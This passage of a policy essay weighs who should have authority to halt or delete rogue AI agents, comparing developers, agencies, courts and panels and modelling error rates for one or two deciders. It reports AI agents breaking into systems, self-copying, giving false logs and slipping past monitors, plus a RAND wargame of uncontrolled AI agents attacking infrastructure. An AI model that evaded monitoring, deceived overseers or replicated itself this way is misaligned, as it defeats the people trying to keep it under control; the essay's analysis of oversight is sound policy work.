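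The number of copies makes the problem harder. If each of the 3,000 copies is a separate moral patient, Otsuka's view would require officials to weigh all of them against the people they hope to save. Thomson's reasoning seems to set no limit on how many attackers a victim may kill. Many philosophers find that hard to accept when the attackers are not fully to blame.

Neither argument covers a copy that threatens nobody. If a business uses the same open-weight model to sort invoices, its copy is a bystander. A hunting program that deleted it by mistake would wrong the business and, if such systems have moral status, the copy as well. The makers of a hunter/killer AI would also have to consider their own creation, since they might be making a moral patient only to send it into a fight and then delete it.

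## Who should decide to halt an AI

Stopping an AI is justified only if the threat is real, and someone has to judge whether it is, often within hours and on incomplete evidence. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be right. They also cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

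Who should decide depends partly on what the kill switch shuts off. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, RAND's Michael Vermeer says that stopping an AI in one building could be as easy as pulling a plug. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares an agent to a stage play in which the model is an actor and the harness is the stage and script. If OpenAI withdraws its model, the harness can call one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company. An official with power over one AI company could therefore interrupt such an agent but not stop it. Nguyen thinks only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work, but even then the harness would still be on its computers when the internet came back.

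### Comparing the candidates

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume that each decider has the legal power to order a halt.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes | Best on its own servers, poor elsewhere | High, because a halt costs it money | Weak unless it must report | Low |
| Security agency | Hours | Good on attackers, weaker on models | Moderate, because it may use the model itself | Moderate, but often secret | High |
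| Head of government | Hours, once briefed | Depends on advisers | High, because companies can be allies or critics | Elections | Highest |
| Court | Hours to days | Poor without technical advice | Low | Written reasons and appeals | Low |
| Expert panel | Hours, if members are on call | Good | Moderate, because many experts have industry ties | Weak | Low |
| International body | Days or longer | Depends on what governments share | High, because rivals want to slow each other down | Weak | Low if members can block a halt |
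| Individual acting alone | Minutes | Often limited to one machine | Varies | Criminal and civil courts | High |

The developer can act fastest because it controls the servers and has the records of what its agents did. OpenAI now uses an AI to read its agents' reasoning and alert staff to danger. Axios reports that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks designed for the test, and half of the attacks escaped detection every time.

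A developer that halts its own model loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival, so it will rarely do so without reason but may wait too long. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic told the BBC that most AI laboratories have ways to shut down their systems, but that lawmakers may need to make such mechanisms mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. The security researcher Gary McGraw compares this to expecting cult members to report objectively on their cult.

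McGraw's comparison is too harsh. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But evaluators who need a company's permission for access may lose it after an embarrassing report. A developer should be free to halt its own AI at any time, but someone else should also be able to order a halt.

#### Agencies and heads of government

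A security agency may know things about an attack that companies don't. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill he introduced in November would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine each model, with a possible 30-day extension. That timeline may suit a product release, but it is too slow for an AI that is already attacking hospitals. An agency that relies on a model for its own work would also have a reason to keep it running.

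A head of government can overrule a hesitant agency, but she can also use a halt to punish a company she dislikes. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the company was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the withdrawal and, as Rozenshtein notes, wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have "kicked" the company out. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted for political reasons, but Anthropic's customers could not easily rule that out.

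Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein describes the letter Amodei's company received as "standardless" and urges Congress to set standards and a process.

#### Courts, panels and international bodies

Judges are more independent than the developer or the government, but they can't start a case themselves. If the developer doesn't know what its agents are doing and the government hasn't noticed, nobody will apply for an order. Judges are therefore better placed to approve or review a halt than to watch for emergencies.

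An expert panel could have some of a judge's independence and better technical knowledge. The closest existing body is the Japanese commission that approves operations to neutralise cyberattacks, though it rules on requests from the police and military. California has begun setting up an expert group to study whether kill switches are feasible, according to the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi, but that group would not decide when to use one. A panel with that power would need members on call at night, and rules to keep them from judging companies they had recently worked for or invested in.

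An international body could coordinate a halt in many countries, which no national agency can do. But governments would have to share secrets with it, and a government whose company was in the lead might refuse to believe that the company's AI was dangerous. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with valid authorisation, according to Axios. This would make cooperation easier to enforce, because countries that agreed to build the mechanism into all advanced chips could stop an AI by withholding authorisation. Older chips without the mechanism would keep working.

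#### Acting alone

An individual, like the technician who deletes one copy to keep the ventilators running, can act faster than any committee. But this is dangerous when many people can each act alone. Suppose 100 engineers could each halt an AI, and each did so in 5% of false alarms. If they judged independently, at least one would halt it in 99.4% of false alarms. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the person who most overestimates the danger decides for everyone.

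The unilateralist's curse is much weaker for the technician, who can stop only one copy of the AI and probably has no time to ask anyone. It applies fully to freelance programmers who could each release a program onto thousands of computers to find and destroy the AI.

### What players chose in RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

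At the start, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have occurred around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to do. A week later in the story, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

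Before the players knew the cause, their advice depended heavily on who or what they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war requiring a forceful response, including preparations to stop China from acting around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

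They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. When they feared further attacks, they became more willing to take aggressive and disruptive steps.

Once they knew about the AI, players in all four sessions wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups wanted to shut down the machines at greatest risk, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do so and would need help from the companies that made and ran them. They noted that most AI expertise was in private companies and that the government would depend on network owners for information about what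 the AI was doing. A security council may therefore have the authority to order a halt but not know enough to choose a target.

In two sessions, the players argued about what the public should do. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The players did not reach agreement in either session.

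The exercise is better evidence of what advisers would want to know than of what a real council would do. Smith and colleagues don't count how many players favoured each option, and nobody tested whether any of the options would work. RAND also told the players after a week that an AI was responsible, whereas a real council might wait longer for proof.

### The dispute over a government switch

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that developers, governments and groups of world leaders should all be able to stop dangerous AI. Its best point is that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system may need hours or days to find the right person there and persuade them to act. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when it disclosed the attack without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. A regulator with evidence of danger at several companies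 would also need a way to stop all their systems at once.

ControlAI also wants regular shutdown drills. It cites the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour, and suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. That would cost some money, but hospitals and electricity companies would learn before an emergency which of their systems fail without AI.

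Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act doubt that Homeland Security would use a shutdown power well or in time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the law immediately against a cyberattack. He thinks misuse is much more likely, and that any mandatory switch over a communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if abused. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. In 2010 Congress considered an emergency power over the internet, but the proposal failed partly because it might have threatened free speech and created a single point of failure.

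Thierer is right to worry about abuse, but rejecting the bill would not remove the danger. In June the government used an export control letter to stop two models, under fewer conditions than the bill would impose. His objection supports strict limits on a shutdown power at least as much as it supports having no such power.

Other critics worry about hackers. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a switch would create new dangers for essential infrastructure without solving the problem of rogue AI. It recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* makes a similar case by comparison with the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while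 guaranteeing the government a way to read them. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit this access.

The article accepts that the Clipper Chip is an imperfect comparison for an AI kill switch, because the chip exposed private messages, whereas an attacker who took over a kill switch could turn off services. But turning off an AI that banks and power grids depend on could be very damaging. The article also warns that foreign governments may avoid American AI if Washington can disable it.

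This objection is strongest against a switch that officials could operate remotely. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company, and most laboratories already have a way to stop their models. An attacker could still forge an order or trick an employee into obeying one, so companies would need a reliable way to verify orders. Foreign customers' fears are harder to address, because a court in Washington may not reassure them.

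Hasty halts would also hurt businesses. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that a switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Small firms might lose most because they are less able to pay for several models and so more likely to depend on one.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The quotation in the headline goes on to describe those superintelligences as "created in the US". A British switch could stop an AI running in a British data centre, though it would do little about one running in Texas. Having its own procedure would also put Britain in a better position to ask Washington for help.

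### One decider or two

Requiring a second person to approve a halt makes wrongful halts rarer but missed emergencies more common. If each of two deciders wrongly orders a halt in 5% of false alarms and misses 10% of real emergencies, and their mistakes are independent, then requiring both to agree reduces wrongful halts to 0.25% of false alarms but raises missed emergencies to 19%.

If both must agree, a wrong halt requires two mistakes, so the rate of wrong halts falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the AI keeps running if either misses the emergency, and the chance of that is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If either may act alone, wrong halts rise to 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75%, while missed emergencies fall to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

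The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 alarms, of which 20 are real.

| Rule | Wrong halts | Missed emergencies | Average number of wrong halts | Average number of missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 5% | 10% | 49 | 2 |
| Both must agree | 0.25% | 19% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Either may act | 9.75% | 1% | 95.6 | 0.2 |

Giving more people a veto makes failure to act more likely. If five governments on an international body each had a veto and each independently missed 10% of emergencies, the body would fail to act in 41% of them.

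#### Why real deciders are not independent

The figures change if the deciders make the same mistakes. Suppose the second decider copies the first half the time. Wrong halts then rise from 0.25% to 2.6% when both must agree, and missed emergencies rise from 1% to 5.5% when either may act.

Anthropic's monitoring test shows that a monitor's errors can be strongly related across runs. The system caught eight of the 40 attacks in all ten runs, so each run caught at least a fifth of them. If every attack had been equally likely to be caught and the runs had been independent, at most about four attacks would have been expected to escape all ten runs, but 20 did. Running the same kind of monitor again did little to find the attacks it was bad at recognising.

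Officials who share a decision can make the same mistake for similar reasons. The homeland security secretary and the president may read the same intelligence report, and an AI that gives false logs to its developer may deceive everyone who relies on those logs. A secretary who owes her job to the president may also know which answer he wants. And if each official assumes the other has checked the evidence carefully, both may check it less carefully than they would alone.

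People who decide independently whether to halt an AI need different evidence as well as different employers. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak of Fable 5 was, though both were arguing about the same tester's findings. A second tester with no ties to either might have helped more than having another person approve the order.

### Making a halt safer to order

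Written triggers for a halt would give officials less room to favour friends or punish critics. The triggers should be events that an outsider can check, such as the discovery of a model's weights on another company's server. Officials would still need some discretion, because nobody can list every danger in advance and an AI might hide the evidence that a trigger has been met. A halt based on discretion alone could expire sooner than one based on a written trigger.

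Officials should start with the narrowest reversible step that is safe. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. If an AI may be about to copy its weights elsewhere, the narrowest safe step is to pause it completely.

A pause also gives a court time to act. Berin Szoka of TechFreedom, a free-market think tank, said of the earlier internet proposal that no definition of critical infrastructure, however tight, would prevent abuse "without meaningful judicial review". Suppose either decider can order a pause, and a judge hears from both sides within hours. If she cancels 80% of the wrong pauses and 2% of the right ones, about 2% of false alarms lead to a lasting halt, and the government fails to stop the AI in about 3% of real emergencies. Both figures are lower than with a single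 decider. The improvement depends on the judge having better evidence than the officials had in the first hour, so she would need her own technical adviser.

Automatic expiry makes the government justify a halt repeatedly. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days and ended without a court ruling. If they had expired after three days, Commerce would have had to renew them or let them lapse. Gottheimer's bill would similarly let a developer release its model if the government didn't finish its review in time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company's request for reconsideration fails if the secretary doesn't answer it. Gottheimer's approach is fairer when a halt is costing a company millions of dollars a day. But an order should not lapse just because no judge is available at night, so officials need to be able to renew it by telephone.

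Published reports would come too late to prevent the mistakes they describe, but they would help prevent later ones. Nobody knows how often decision-makers would halt an AI wrongly or miss an emergency, and the 5% and 10% above are only examples. A government that reported every halt, every refusal to order one and what investigators later found would gradually learn these rates. At present the evidence comes mainly from the companies. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* quotes an expert who describes AI oversight as an honour system, and says no Western government has yet built a way to audit AI systems independently in real time.

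### Whether deletion needs a stricter rule

A company can restart a model after a wrongful pause, but a dental clinic may never recover files that a hunting program deleted. The two-decider example suggests that who has to agree should depend on whether the action can be undone.

Among the 1,000 alarms, exactly one of the two deciders wants to act in about 97 cases, and the threat is real in fewer than four of them. So the chance of a real threat is only 3.7% when the deciders disagree, compared with 87% when both want to act.

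Under the invented costs used earlier to compare a hunt with an order, ordering a company to stop its AI is worthwhile if the threat is more than 2% likely, while a hunt is worthwhile only if it is more than 10% likely. One decider's vote would therefore justify the order, but a hunt would need votes from both deciders. Counting each dollar lost by an innocent owner as five would raise the hunt's threshold to 50%. Two votes would still be enough if the deciders had reached their views independently, but not if both had read the same faulty report.

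A sensible rule would let the developer or a security agency pause an AI on the developer's servers, with a judge reviewing the agency's orders within hours. Deleting software from other people's computers should need prior approval from both the agency and a judge, based on evidence from more than one source. Where possible, the program sent to those computers should stop the AI and lock its files instead of deleting them, so that the owner or investigators can undo a mistake. A program that only locks files should need the same approval, because it would still enter the computer without the owner's permission.

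Waiting for a judge gives an AI time to copy itself, but the added spread is often small. If copies double daily, a six-hour delay increases their number by 19%. If they double every 54 minutes, about the time each new copy took in one laboratory test, the same delay increases their number about a hundredfold. For an AI that spreads that fast, a judge would have to approve the method and a description of the target before the outbreak. Officials would then have to show only that the AI fits the description.
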